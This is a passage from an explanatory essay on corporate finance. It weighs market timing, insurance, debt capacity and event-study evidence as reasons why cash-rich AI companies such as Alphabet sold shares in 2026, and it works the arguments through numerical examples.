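- Investors accept a low return, so they apply a low discount rate to future profits.
- Investors are very unsure how profitable the firm will be.

Only the second makes shares a cheaper way to raise money. The third, uncertainty, raises share prices through compounding, even though it usually puts buyers off. If a firm pays no dividends and grows at 10% for ten years, $100 of assets becomes $259. If it is equally likely to grow at 0% or at 20%, the average result is $360, because the gain from faster growth is much larger than the loss from slower growth. Pástor and Veronesi think that technological revolutions raise this kind of uncertainty. In an earlier version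 of the work, *Stock Prices and IPO Waves*, they conclude that prices at the peak of the late-1990s boom fit plausible assumptions in a model where nobody makes a mistake. If they are right, an AI share can look far too expensive and still be worth its price.

When investors accept a lower return, selling shares becomes a cheaper way to raise money, even if the shares are fairly priced. A plant that earns $9 a year forever is worth $90 when investors want 10% and $112.50 when they want 8%. If the plant costs $100, the fall to 8% makes it worth building, and the laundry can sell shares at a fair price to fund it. The old shareholders gain because the plant is worth more than it costs, and, unlike with mispricing, the buyers lose nothing.

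### High prices without mistaken investors

Pástor and Veronesi use this idea to explain why companies go public in waves. In 1996, 845 American firms listed their shares, compared with only 87 in 2002. In the model, inventors hold patents, and each can list a company and invest some of the proceeds in production. The investment is irreversible, so an inventor may prefer to wait for better conditions, meaning a lower required return, higher expected profits or more uncertainty. When conditions improve, many waiting inventors list at once. Inventors and investors have the same information, and every share sells at its fair value. The waves appear in the simulation even though only one new invention arrives each period.

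Using data from 1960 to 2002, Pástor and Veronesi found more listings after the market had risen, after profits had improved and after analysts had raised their forecasts of long-term growth. The number of listings was not significantly related to the level of market value relative to book value. This fits poorly with market timing, which implies that firms sell when prices are high rather than when they have just risen. Pástor and Veronesi say that their findings do not disprove the mispricing story.

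A second account treats a growing firm as the owner of options. Suppose a finished plant is worth $100 today and will be worth either $130 or $80 next year. The right to build one next year for $100 will then be worth either $30 or nothing. Ignoring interest, that right is worth $12 today, because buying 60% of a plant with $12 of your own money and $48 of borrowed money gives the same payoffs. The plant's value rises 30% or falls 20%, while the right's value rises 150% or falls 100%, so the right is five times as risky as the plant.

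Carlson, Fisher and Giammarino (2006), in *Corporate Investment and Asset Price Dynamics*, explain share sales through a firm's options to build. A firm sells shares to build when these options have become valuable, which is after its share price has risen. Building turns risky options into safer assets, so investors accept a lower return. Buyers of the new shares therefore earn less without having overpaid. In the model, the share price rises before the sale and falls on the announcement, and returns are low afterwards. With realistic numbers, the model comes close to the main patterns in the data.

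The third account is simply that firms invest more when investors require a low return. High investment is then followed by low returns, whether or not the firm sells shares. Lyandres, Sun and Zhang found that firms selling shares invest more than similar firms that do not, which explains part of the poor returns after sales. Li and colleagues build a similar model that adds a cost of raising money from outside shareholders.

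These accounts explain why a firm might build when prices are high, and why it would sell shares if it had no other way to pay, but they fit a cash-rich firm poorly. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, the firm has no money until it lists. If selling shares is costly, as in Li and colleagues' model, a firm ought to use its own cash first. A low required return could explain why Alphabet built data centres, but not why it sold shares, unless the spending was going to exceed its cash.

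### Investors who agree with the managers

Amy Dittmar and Anjan Thakor's *Why Do Firms Issue Equity?* (2007) offers another reason why firms sell shares when prices are high. In their theory, managers and investors can disagree about a project even when they have the same facts, so fuller disclosure, which eases adverse selection, would not settle the disagreement.

Suppose the laundry has no spare cash and its managers think a $100 plant will be worth $120. If investors agree, they will pay $10.20 a share, which is also what the managers think a share will be worth after the sale. If investors think the plant will be worth only $70, they will pay $9.70, and the managers will believe they are selling the shares for too little. Lenders who share the investors' doubts still expect the laundry to repay them, so disagreement raises the cost of borrowing much less than the cost of selling shares.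 Managers therefore borrow when investors are likely to disagree with them and sell shares when investors are likely to agree. The share price is high at those times because investors like the managers' plans.

Dittmar and Thakor tested this against the rival theories on American firms. They treated investors as more likely to agree with managers when the firm had beaten analysts' earnings forecasts and when those forecasts were close together. Firms that scored high on these measures were more likely to choose shares over debt, and the measures added explanatory power beyond market timing and adverse selection. The test supports the theory, but the measures may also pick up overpricing. Investors may have become too excited about a firm that keeps beating forecasts, and analysts who all agree may all be wrong. Agreement and overpricing can therefore look the same until the firm's later results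 are known.

The theory gives a cash-rich firm a reason to prefer shares to debt, but a weaker reason to raise money at all, because its managers can spend the cash they have without anyone's agreement. Perhaps they sell shares while investors agree with them because they doubt the agreement will last.

### Telling mispricing from its rivals

Low returns after a sale don't show which explanation is right, because market timing, a lower required return and the options account all predict them. *Characteristic-Based Expected Returns and Corporate Events* also reports that the apparent shortfall shrinks or disappears when the benchmark accounts for features such as size and profitability. The timing of the low returns is more useful evidence. If investors had overpriced the shares, much of the fall should come when bad news arrives, such as on the days the firm reports earnings, whereas if they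 had merely accepted a lower return, the shares should do slightly worse than average throughout the year.

A second test is whether the firm spends the money or saves it. In the options and investment theories, the firm sells shares and spends the money at about the same time, whereas a patient market timer saves it. But a firm insuring against a downturn also saves the money, so this test does not clearly separate market timing from insurance.

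Risk provides a third. Carlson, Fisher and Giammarino (2010), in *SEO Risk Dynamics*, found that beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the whole market, rises before a share sale and falls gradually afterwards. The options account explains the gradual fall if the firm has committed itself to a programme of spending, because the bills still to come act like a debt. Overpricing can also explain the pattern, but only if it affects many shares together, and measures of investor mood did help to predict the fall in beta after 1996. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that managers spot errors in their own share price, but leaves open the possibility that they sell into general booms. Market volatility falls before firms sell new shares and rises afterwards. Eom (2011), in *Seasoned Equity Offerings and Market Volatility*, considers this a contradiction of the options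 account, but found little sign that firms decide to sell because volatility has changed.

For market timing to work, managers also need to know something that the market doesn't. They know how busy their firm's data centres are, for example, and which customers plan to renew. But American securities law makes a company liable if it leaves important facts out of its offering documents, so it can't safely sell shares based on important facts it keeps secret. Managers therefore have to judge public facts better than the market does. *Rational Stock Market Catering* questions whether the typical manager can, given that professional money managers do so much of the investing. Managers can also seem better at timing than they are. If more firms sell shares as prices rise, many sales will come just before a fall, even if nobody predicted it. Pástor and Veronesi attribute this argument to Paul Schultz.

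Market timing has a further difficulty with the AI companies. The most obvious reason their shares might be overpriced is that investors expect too much from AI. Managers who believed that would also have to believe that their data centres were a poor investment, yet they were planning to spend more on them every year. Market timing and rising spending are compatible if managers think investors overvalue some other part of the business, if they are building partly to please the market, or if they feel they can't stop while their rivals go on. But managers who believe in AI as much as their spending suggests would not think that enthusiasm for AI had made their shares overpriced.

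## Theory: insuring against a downturn and avoiding more debt

Managers who think their shares are fairly priced may still want to sell some, either because they fear that money will be hard to raise later or because they don't want to borrow. The first reason, insurance, affects when a firm raises money, and the second affects which kind it raises. A firm that only wanted insurance could sell a 40-year bond today and put the proceeds in the bank, while one that only wanted to avoid debt could spend its own cash and sell shares when that ran out. So a firm with $127 billion in the bank probably sells shares for both reasons, because it expects to use up its cash and doesn't want to borrow the rest.

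### Why a company would insure itself

*Risk Management* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1992) argues that protection against bad years is worth paying for when outside money costs a firm more than money it already has, because a bad year can then force it to skip good projects. This holds even if shareholders can spread their own risks, which is why Modigliani and Miller's reasoning implies that a company has no need to insure itself.

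*A Framework for Risk Management* illustrates the idea with numbers for an imaginary company, Omega Drug. Omega wants to spend $200 million on research next year, which would bring in future cash worth $290 million today. Spending only $100 million would bring in cash worth $160 million. Omega already has too much debt to borrow more, and it is reluctant to sell shares. Half its sales are abroad, so its cash flow will be $100 million, $200 million or $300 million depending on the exchange rate, with each amount equally likely.

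Omega can make currency trades that gain $100 million when the dollar rises and lose $100 million when it falls. If the dollar rises, the gain pays for research that adds $130 million of value. If it falls, Omega had no better use for the money it loses. On average, the trades themselves make no money but leave Omega $10 million better off.

The benefit comes from diminishing returns. Omega's second $100 million of research brings in $130 million and its third only $70 million, so it gains by moving money from years when it has too much to years when it has too little. Shareholders could make the same currency trades themselves, but they would then hold the winnings, and Omega could get that money only by selling new shares.

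Selling shares early also gives a firm cash for a future bad year. But Omega's trades cost nothing on average, whereas a firm that sells shares pays fees and has to hold the cash until it needs it.

### Selling shares before the cash runs out

Bolton, Chen and Wang turned this into a full model in *Market Timing, Investment, and Risk Management*. Funding conditions switch at random between good times, which last ten years on average, and crises, which last two. To sell shares in good times, the firm pays 6% of the money raised plus a fixed fee of 0.5% of its capital stock (its plant and equipment). In a crisis, the fixed fee is 50%. That figure is a guess, because firms sell too few shares in a crisis to measure it. Holding cash costs 1.5% a year, roughly the tax on the interest it earns.

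When this firm runs out of cash in a crisis, it sells off up to 40% of its plant a year, and one more dollar in the bank would raise its value by about $24. In good times, it therefore sells shares before its cash runs out. It does this when cash falls to 2.7% of its capital stock, raises another 12.8%, and keeps the money in the bank without investing any faster.

The threshold depends on the fixed fee and on how long the firm expects good times to last. If they last two years on average, it sells shares when cash falls to 7.1% of capital. If they last a hundred years, it waits until its cash runs out. It also waits until then if the fixed fee is 2% of capital. With no fixed fee, it sells when cash falls to 9.2% of capital, in small amounts that are just enough to stop cash falling further. This is much like an at-the-market programme. Very large companies are closest to this case because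 their fixed costs are tiny relative to their size.

But all these firms are nearly out of cash when they sell shares. In the same model, a firm whose cash exceeds 37% of its capital stock returns the excess to shareholders, for instance by buying back shares. For $127 billion to be 2.7% of Alphabet's capital stock, the capital stock would have to be worth $4.7 trillion, roughly the whole company's market value.

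The comparison somewhat understates the case for the insurance explanation, because the firm in the model has the same investment opportunities every year, while Alphabet expected its spending to jump. Nangle (2026), in *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?*, reports that the rating agency S&P assumes the six largest American AI spenders will spend more than $7 trillion in the five years to 2030. An equal sixth of that is almost $1.2 trillion. At its early 2026 rate, Alphabet's operating cash flow would total about $870 billion over five years, leaving a gap of about $300 billion, more than twice the company's cash. This is a crude estimate, since the six won't spend equally and Alphabet's cash flow could grow, but with numbers like these a cash-rich company can still expect to need outside money within a few years.

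Bolton, Chen and Wang also leave out debt, so a firm in their model has to sell shares to raise outside money. *Leverage Dynamics and Financial Flexibility* (Bolton, Wang and Yang, 2020) adds debt. The firm then normally borrows when it needs outside money, and pays down debt when it makes a profit. It keeps its leverage low because selling shares is expensive and it doesn't want heavy losses to force it to do so. A firm that can borrow therefore insures itself mainly by limiting its debt, which gives it less reason to sell shares early.

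### Sell now or wait: the break-even chance

The laundry may gain by selling shares early if the market could shut before it needs the money. Suppose it may need $100 next year for a second plant that would add $30 of value. Selling $100 of shares today costs the old holders $5 in fees and discount, and keeping the money for a year costs another $1.50, at the 1.5% rate in Bolton, Chen and Wang's model. If the laundry waits, it can sell the shares next year at the same $5 cost, but if the market has shut by then, it can't build the plant and loses the $30 of value.

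Suppose first that the laundry is certain to need the money. Selling now costs $6.50. If p is the chance that the market shuts, waiting costs on average 5 × (1 − p) + 30 × p, or 5 + 25p dollars. The two costs are equal when p is 1.5/25, or 6%. If the managers think the chance of a shutdown is above 6%, they should sell now.

The answer changes a lot if the laundry may not need the money, for instance because its own cash may be enough. Let q be the chance that it needs outside money. Waiting now costs only q × (5 + 25p), and the break-even chance of a shut market becomes

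p = (6.5 − 5q) / 25q

| Chance that the firm needs outside money next year | Break-even chance that the market shuts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6% |
| 75% | 15% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 25% | 84% |
| 20% | none: waiting is always better |

The laundry should wait if the chance of needing the money is below about 22%, even if it knows the market will shut. A firm with plenty of cash is near the bottom of the table, unless its managers know that large bills are coming.

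A downturn can hurt the old holders even if the market stays open. If the laundry could still sell shares next year but only at 20% less than they were worth, raising $100 would cost the old holders about $22 on top of the $5, which is nearly as bad as losing the plant.

Insurance is also worth more when missing an investment would cost more. Suppose the laundry would lose its customers to a rival if it didn't build the plant, so that missing the plant costs $130 instead of $30. With a 25% chance of needing the money, the break-even chance of a shut market falls from 84% to 17%. Executives could therefore rationally insure against a shortage they think unlikely if they believe that falling behind in AI would ruin their company, but not if they think they would lose only the profit from one data centre.

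This argument assumes that the plant is still worth building when the market shuts. Froot and colleagues argue that a firm's protection should depend on what happens to its investment opportunities as well as its funding. This seriously limits the argument for AI companies, because if AI disappoints, investors will stop buying AI shares, but new data centres will also be less worth building. A laundry that waited would then have saved $6.50 and lost nothing, because it would no longer want the plant. The insurance is useful in a slump with some other cause, such as a banking crisis, when money is scarce but customers keep ordering computing.

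Cash raised beforehand is useful even in an AI bust if a company has already committed to leases and chip orders, because it must pay for them whether or not the data centres still look worthwhile.

### Tax savings against the cost of default

A firm can raise the same cash by selling bonds instead of shares. The standard explanation for why it might still sell shares is the trade-off theory. As Myers describes it in *Financing of Corporations*, firms balance the tax advantages of borrowing against the costs of financial distress.

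Suppose the laundry pays 21% tax and can borrow at 5%. Each $100 of debt costs $5 a year in interest, which cuts the laundry's tax bill by $1.05. Bankruptcy would cost $200 in legal fees and lost customers, and becomes more likely as debt grows.

| Debt | Tax saved each year | Yearly chance of bankruptcy | Expected cost of bankruptcy | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1.05 | 0% | $0 | $1.05 |
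| $200 | $2.10 | 0.2% | $0.40 | $1.70 |
| $300 | $3.15 | 0.7% | $1.40 | $1.75 |
| $400 | $4.20 | 1.5% | $3.00 | $1.20 |

The laundry does best with about $300 of debt, but borrowing $200 would leave it just five cents a year worse off. If the managers estimated the chance of bankruptcy at 0.8% instead of 0.7%, $200 would be best.

DeAngelo (2022), in *The Capital Structure Puzzle*, argues that managers don't know enough to find the best mix of debt and shares precisely, and that they care more about having reliable access to money. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote that in such matters "the latitude for opinion, or subjective judgment here, is wide." General Motors and Ford were in the same business at the same time but had very different financial policies. So if one AI company sells shares while a similar rival sells bonds, neither has necessarily made a mistake, and the difference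 may be due more to their managers' judgment than to their finances.

### Debt overhang

Debt can also harm a firm that never goes bankrupt, a problem economists now call debt overhang. Stewart Myers described it in a 1977 article, first released as a working paper (Myers (1976), *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*).

Suppose a firm's only asset is the right to build a plant next year for $100. The plant will be worth $250, $150 or $60, with equal probability. With no debt, shareholders put up the $100 in the two better cases and gain $150 or $50, so the firm is worth $66.67 today, ignoring interest.

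Now suppose the firm has borrowed money and promised to repay $80 once the plant is finished. If the plant will be worth $150, the shareholders would have to put in $100 and would keep only $70 after paying the lenders. They refuse, so the firm never builds a plant worth $50 more than it costs. The firm is worth $50 instead of $66.67.

Lenders can anticipate this. If the firm promises them $50, the shareholders are still just willing to build in two cases out of three, so lenders will advance $33.33. If it promises $60, the shareholders will build only in the best case, so lenders will advance only $20 despite the larger promise. Myers says this was, as far as he knew, the first explanation of a limit on borrowing that would hold even in perfect markets.

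A loan contract requiring the firm to take every good project wouldn't work, because managers estimate what the plant would be worth and can always give a low figure. Debt that falls due before the firm has to decide whether to build does less harm, because the lenders either get their money or take over the firm and build the plant themselves.

Debt overhang occurs only when lenders doubt that they will be repaid, and Alphabet's lenders had little reason for doubt in June 2026. So it explains Alphabet's choice only if the managers were looking several years ahead, to a time when the company would owe far more.

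Myers's argument has a second part that applies even to a company with no doubtful debt. He distinguishes assets whose value depends on further spending, which he compares to options, from assets that are worth something without it. Myers and Read (2020), in *Real Options, Taxes and Financial Leverage*, find that the target debt ratio for an option to invest is almost always negative, so the firm should hold cash against it.

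The right to build a $100 plant, described earlier, pays the same as 60% of a finished plant with $48 borrowed against it. If a finished plant can support debt equal to 40% of its value, 60% of a plant can support $24. The right already carries the equivalent of $48 in debt, which is $24 too much, so its owner should keep $24 in cash. A company whose share price rests largely on data centres it hasn't built yet should therefore owe less than a company with the same value in finished ones, which makes $127 billion in the bank look less excessive.

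### Keeping the ability to borrow in reserve

In pecking order theory, a firm borrows before it sells shares. DeAngelo points out that the underlying model covers only one round of funding, so the firm takes whatever is cheapest today without considering the future. In practice, he argues, firms keep "dry powder", meaning cash and unused borrowing capacity, and rebuild it after using it.

DeAngelo, Linda DeAngelo and Toni Whited modeled this in 2011. In their model, a firm borrows to meet an unforeseen need, then repays the loan so that it can borrow again. Unused debt capacity is in one way a cheaper reserve than cash. The laundry loses $1.50 a year on every $100 it keeps in the bank, but only about $1.05 on every $100 it could borrow and doesn't, which is the tax saving it gives up.

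If a firm thinks this way, it might pay for predictable spending by selling shares and keep its debt capacity for surprises. But lenders can stop lending in a crisis, so debt capacity is less reliable than cash in the bank when the firm needs it most. The theory also doesn't explain why a firm would sell shares to protect its debt capacity when it could spend its cash instead.

Managers who want low leverage in 2030 may find it easier to sell shares while their firms owe little than to persuade shareholders to reduce debt later. In *The Leverage Ratchet Effect*, Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues (2018) found that once a firm has debt, its shareholders resist reducing it, however much the reduction would add to the firm's value. Suppose the laundry owed $1,000 and lenders doubted that they would get it all back. If the laundry sold shares to repay half, the other half would become safer, so lenders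 would get part of the benefit that shareholders had paid for. If a firm has to reduce its debt, shareholders tend to prefer selling assets, even when another method would be more efficient.

### Ratings, leases and other promises

Credit ratings make the cost of debt rise in steps instead of gradually. According to Nangle, S&P sets each company a threshold for the ratio of its debt, leases and long-term power contracts to its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The threshold is much lower for a firm with the top triple-A rating than for one that only wants to avoid a junk rating. Suppose a downgrade added 0.2 percentage points to a company's interest rate. On $200 billion of new borrowing, that would cost $400 million a year, so a firm near its threshold has a reason to sell shares even if its chance of default is negligible.

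These ratings depend on an assumption that might worry a cautious manager. S&P's analysts say that the six big spenders don't publish their returns on AI investment, so the agency assumes that the investment will pay off. If S&P dropped that assumption, it could downgrade a company that had borrowed nothing more.

Credit ratings did not seem to force any firm to sell shares in 2026. *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known* (Jones, 2026) reports that S&P expected the big technology firms to have more AI-linked liabilities than it could see, but its top analyst for the sector saw no need to change any ratings.

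Many of those liabilities are off the balance sheet. Suppose the laundry signs a lease on a building at $10 a year for ten years, starting next year, and can't cancel it. At 5% interest, those payments are worth about $77 today, and the laundry has to make them just as it would have to repay a bank loan. But the laundry's balance sheet doesn't show this debt until the lease starts.

In September 2026 Moody's, another rating agency, counted about $2.8 trillion of AI-related promises of this kind at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, up from $350 billion in 2023 (杨, *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元*). These included more than $1 trillion of leases on data centres still to be built, $1.57 trillion of purchase contracts and $137 billion of guarantees. By November the five firms' leases that had not yet started came to about $1.3 trillion, all of it in footnotes to their accounts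 (Sean, 2026, *Leases Not Yet Commenced*).

It would be wrong to add the whole $2.8 trillion to the companies' debt. Moody's notes that not all of the promises will lead to payments. An order for next year's chips may also already be in a company's capital spending plans, and if the company later borrows to pay for them, counting both the order and the loan counts the same money twice. Leases are the part that most resembles borrowing. The total covers five firms that differ widely, so it can't show how much debt capacity Alphabet or Meta had left, but the commitments do mean that their balance sheets overstated that capacity.

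### Why chips support less debt than buildings

A data centre consists of a building that may last for decades and chips that may be out of date in a few years. Lenders want a loan to shrink at least as fast as the value of its collateral. If the laundry borrows $100 at 5% for a building and repays it over 20 years, it pays about $8 a year. If it borrows $100 for machines that last four years and repays it over that time, it pays about $28 a year. The total interest is lower, but the yearly payment is three and a half times as large, and a firm in a slump fails when it can't make that payment.

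Resale value makes the difference larger. An empty building can become a warehouse, but nobody knows what a four-year-old AI chip will fetch, because that depends on how good newer chips are. Companies would also tend to sell old chips at the same time, when AI demand was weak and buyers were few. Bolton, Chen and Wang assume that a firm's assets fetch their full value in good times and only 30% of it in a crisis, to reflect sales of this kind.

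Myers's distinction supports the same conclusion without relying on risk. Chips earn money only if their owner keeps paying for power, repairs and software, and replaces them when they wear out. Each payment is a choice, and a firm with heavy debt might skip it, so chips are more like an option than a finished building is.

The argument is strongest for a company that owns little besides data centres. Myers notes that most lenders rely on the value of the whole company as a going concern. Alphabet's bondholders rely mostly on its search advertising, and they can safely ignore the resale price of its chips as long as the advertising brings in far more than the interest. Ignoring that price becomes riskier as chips make up more of a company's value.

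### Between debt and shares

Mandatory convertible preferred stock gives a firm some of the protection that ordinary shares do. Suppose the laundry raises $100 by selling one of three securities: ten ordinary shares at $10 each that pay no dividend; the same preferred stock as before, with a $5 yearly dividend and reference prices of $10 and $12; or a bond that pays 5% interest. The three can be compared by what the laundry has handed over after three years.

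| Share price after three years | Ordinary shares | Mandatory convertible | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $60 | $75 | $115 |
| $15 | $150 | $140 | $115 |

The laundry's existing shareholders give up least with ordinary shares in the bad case and with the bond in the good case. Preferred stock falls between them in both cases. A firm that expects large bills in three years may accept paying preferred dividends, even though they bring no tax saving, because it never has to repay the $100 in cash.

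### Should a strong firm simply borrow?

The obvious objection to this theory is that Alphabet could borrow whenever it liked. In August 2026, two months after its share sale, it sold $25 billion of bonds, for which investors placed about $115 billion of orders (Dina, 2026, *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*). It had to offer a slightly higher yield than on some of its existing bonds, but its longest bond still paid only 1.3 percentage points more than US government debt. Shareholders expect a much higher return than bondholders, and interest is tax-deductible.

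Most of the apparent saving from borrowing is an illusion because, as in Modigliani and Miller's benchmark, cheap debt leaves shareholders with more of the risk. The remaining saving is in tax. On $80 billion borrowed at 5%, it would come to $840 million a year, or about half of one percent of Alphabet's operating cash flow. Alphabet would benefit only once it had spent the money, because until then it would pay tax on the interest the money earned, an offset that Myers describes for borrowed money that a firm sets aside. So Alphabet gave up only a little by selling shares instead of borrowing.

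Nobody knows what AI data centres will earn. The usual reply to the objection is that a share sale splits this risk with new shareholders, while a loan leaves all of it with existing ones. A share sale does split the risk, but new shareholders take on only a small part of it. Suppose a firm worth $4.5 trillion sells $50 billion of shares at a fair price and builds data centres that turn out to be worth only $10 billion. The new shareholders own 1.1% of the company, so they bear about $440 million of the $40 billion loss. The existing shareholders bear the rest, which is almost as much as they would have lost if the firm had borrowed.

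Selling shares protects existing shareholders more against a fall in the value of the whole company. Suppose a long-standing shareholder owns $10,000 of shares and the firm raises $50 billion for data centres. If the firm's value then halves, her shares are worth $5,000 if it sold shares and $4,944 if it borrowed. If its value doubles, they are worth $20,000 if it sold shares and $20,111 if it borrowed. If the firm had raised $500 billion and its value halved, she would have $5,000 with a share sale and $4,444 with borrowing. A single $50 billion sale therefore removes a trivial amount of risk for existing shareholders, and the reduction becomes important only if selling shares replaces a long series of loans.

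An ordinary shareholder could also have offset the extra debt in her own portfolio, as in Modigliani and Miller's proof. A founder with most of his wealth in the company can't do that as easily, because selling shares would reduce his voting power or alarm other investors, so he has more reason to want the company to owe less. For everyone else, the case for issuing shares is that in a slump the company has no $50 billion to repay, and its managers can keep building if they still think the data centres are worth it.

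## Share price studies: reactions on the day and returns afterwards

Market timing predicts that people who buy newly sold shares will earn poor returns over the next few years, while insurance and debt avoidance predict roughly ordinary returns. Economists have tested these predictions on thousands of share sales since the 1980s. They mostly agree on how share prices react in the first few days, but still disagree about returns over the following years.

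### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return it would probably have had otherwise. Chen, Dutordoir and Strong (2021), in *Cash-rich seasoned equity issuers*, applied the standard method to 1,683 American share sales between 2000 and 2018. They estimated how strongly each firm's shares moved with the market from 300 to 46 trading days before the announcement. They then took the shares' return over the three days around the announcement and subtracted the return expected from the market's movement alone.

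Suppose the laundry's shares usually move 1.2% when the market moves 1%. In the three days around its share sale, the market falls 1% and the laundry's shares fall 4%. The market's fall accounts for 1.2 points of the drop, so the announcement return is −2.8%.

One company's price change after a share sale means little, because other news moves shares too. Shares in Chen and colleagues' sample typically moved about 4.4% in a day, or about 7.6% over three days. Across 1,683 sales most of this noise cancels out, leaving an uncertainty of about 0.2 percentage points around the average fall of 2.9%. But if a single company's shares typically move 2% in a day, a 3.5% move over three days is unremarkable, and a 4% fall after a share sale is only weak evidence that the sale caused it.

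The choice of benchmark matters little over a few days. A share expected to return 10% a year should return about 0.1% in three days, so a researcher who gets the yearly figure badly wrong can still measure the fall in price accurately. Over five years, the same mistake can be as large as the effect being measured.

An event study measures only the surprise in an announcement. Suppose a firm's shares are worth $100 if it sells no new ones and $96 if it does. If investors put the chance of a sale at 50%, the shares trade at $98 and fall 2% on the news. If they put it at 90%, the fall is only 0.4%. Investors who had watched Alphabet sell shares in June 2026 had more reason to expect a sale from Meta in October, so Meta's price reaction may understate the sale's full effect on its share price.

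Ritter's *Investment Banking and Securities Issuance* (2003) adds that a share sale can reveal both a cash shortfall and bigger investment plans. The price change is the net result, so an event study can measure it precisely without showing its cause.

### The average fall

The average fall in share price when a firm announces a share sale has changed little since the early studies. Asquith and Mullins (1986), in *Equity issues and offering dilution*, found a significant fall of roughly 3%, and Masulis and Korwar published a similar estimate the same year. Ritter put the American average at about 2% in 2003, and Chen and colleagues found 2.9% in a more recent sample. *Wealth Effects of Seasoned Equity Offerings* (2018), a meta-analysis, reports negative reactions in studies from around the world.

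These averages cover only the firms that chose to sell shares. *Self selection and stock returns around corporate security offering announcements* estimates how investors would have reacted if the same American firms had sold a different kind of security. The evidence fits the idea that firms pick the security that will hurt their share price least. If so, selling shares does relatively little damage to the firms that choose it, and a randomly chosen firm would probably see a larger fall if it sold shares.

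The average fall fits almost every explanation for share sales, so researchers have looked at when the fall is larger or smaller. Korajczyk, Lucas and McDonald found smaller falls soon after a firm has published its results, when managers presumably have less private information. Choe, Masulis and Nanda found smaller falls when the economy is growing. Ritter's survey reports both findings, and both are consistent with adverse selection.

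Ritter's best evidence for adverse selection comes from a study of bank mergers by Houston and Ryngaert. A bank that buys another usually pays in its own shares, and it can offer either a fixed number of shares or however many are worth a fixed dollar amount. Suppose the laundry buys a rival for $100 in shares that trade at $10 but turn out to be worth $8. A rival who accepted ten shares gets $80, while one who was promised $100 gets 12½ shares and loses nothing. Share prices fell 3.3% on average for banks that offered a fixed number of shares and 1.1% for banks that promised a fixed amount. Both kinds of bank were making an acquisition, so the difference probably reflects worry about overpriced shares. Promising a fixed amount is like giving a warranty, and a bank with overpriced shares would be reluctant to do it.

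Most of the variation in price reactions between sales remains unexplained, however. Chen and colleagues allowed for a firm's size, age, debt, growth, profits and recent share price, among other things, but these accounted for only about 4% of the variation. They note, citing *Security Offerings*, a survey by Eckbo, Masulis and Norli, that there is little systematic evidence on why some sales bring larger falls than others. Explanations for the size of a particular company's fall are therefore mostly guesswork.

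### The fall as a share of the money raised

A 2% fall in the share price can be a large loss relative to the size of the sale. In Ritter's example, a firm sells new shares equal to 20% of its existing ones, and its price drops 2%. The old holders lose an amount equal to 10% of the money raised, which would make selling shares a very expensive way to raise it.

The same comparison gives absurd results for giant companies. If a company worth $4.5 trillion sells $80 billion of shares and its price drops 2%, existing shareholders lose $90 billion, more than the company raised. The sale can't have caused that whole loss by itself. Giving the new shares away would have lowered the price by only about 1.7%, and selling them at a fair price and then wasting all the money would have lowered it by just under 1.8%.

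Alphabet is so large that neither dilution nor waste of the proceeds can explain its drop of about 4%. Either investors changed their minds about something much bigger than the sale, such as the value of the existing business or the future spending the sale suggested, or the shares fell partly for unrelated reasons.

Whether the fall in price is a cost of the share sale depends on what investors learned from it. Suppose the laundry's shares trade at $10, the managers know that they are worth $9.80, and the share sale makes investors realize it. The price drops 2%, but it would have dropped anyway when the next accounts came out, so holders who planned to keep their shares lose nothing. Only those who sell between the announcement and the next accounts lose. If investors instead mark the shares down because they expect the managers to waste the money, the sale caused the loss. Ritter describes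 both explanations, and we can't tell from the price reaction alone which is right.

### Other ways of raising money

Ritter collected studies of American firms that raised or returned money in different ways. The last column shows how their shares did in the following years compared with shares in similar firms.

| What the firm did | Average reaction to the news | Later gap, per year |
|---|---|---|
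| Sold shares to the public | −1.7% to −2.5% | −3.4% to −5.5% |
| Sold convertible bonds | −1.7% | −2.8% to −6.3% |
| Sold ordinary bonds | −0.1% to −0.5% | −1.9% to −2.0% |
| Took out a bank loan | +0.6% | −7.9% |
| Placed shares privately | +2.4% | −8.2% |
| Bought back shares | +2.1% to +3.5% | +1.9% to +3.4% |

Share price reactions on the day closely follow the pecking order. Prices barely move when a firm announces a bond issue, fall when it announces convertible bonds, which may turn into shares, and fall about as much or slightly more when it announces new ordinary shares.

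The later returns are harder to explain with any theory about shares alone. Firms that took out bank loans did even worse afterwards than firms that sold shares to the public, although borrowing from a bank doesn't involve selling overpriced stock. Ritter notes that shareholders generally gain when firms use cash and lose when they raise it, and thinks this fits managers who like to build empires and investors who are slow to notice. Low returns after a share sale may therefore have less to do with selling shares than with having a lot of new money to spend.

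Share prices rise when firms announce private placements, as one would expect if investors take the buyers' purchase as evidence that the shares are worth the price. But after the 591 American placements in the table, made between 1980 and 1996, the issuers' shares trailed those of similar firms by about 8% a year for roughly three years, which more than wiped out the initial gain. The chosen buyers either knew less than other investors assumed or had some other reason to buy. *The Choice of Seasoned Equity Selling Mechanism*, by Eckbo and Norli, found positive reactions to private placements on the Oslo exchange and no unusual returns afterwards. It also found positive reactions to rights offerings, in which a firm offers the new shares to its existing holders. That fits Myers and Majluf's point that a sale can't favour old holders over new ones when they are the same people.

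Neither study settles whether Berkshire Hathaway's purchase made Alphabet's price more trustworthy. The American firms that placed shares privately were much smaller than Alphabet, and outsiders knew much less about them, so a careful buyer had more to find out.

Event studies don't suit at-the-market programmes, because investors learn from the announcement only that the company may sell shares. Part of the reaction comes later, when the company reports how much it has sold. The nearest comparison is shelf offerings, in which a firm registers shares in advance and can then sell them quickly. Chen and colleagues found that prices fell about 2.5 percentage points more for these than for other sales, after allowing for other differences. They suggest that a quick sale gives the banks less chance to examine the firm and vouch for it. An at-the-market programme should involve even less checking,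 though each sale is so small that a buyer risks little.

### Good projects and wasteful managers

Jung and colleagues found that share prices fell less at firms with good investment opportunities, which they measured by q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Ritter reports that the average reaction for high-q firms was not significantly different from zero. Prices fell more at firms that had a low market value relative to their book value and could apparently have borrowed instead. Jung and colleagues take this as strong support for the theory that some managers sell shares to get money they can spend freely.

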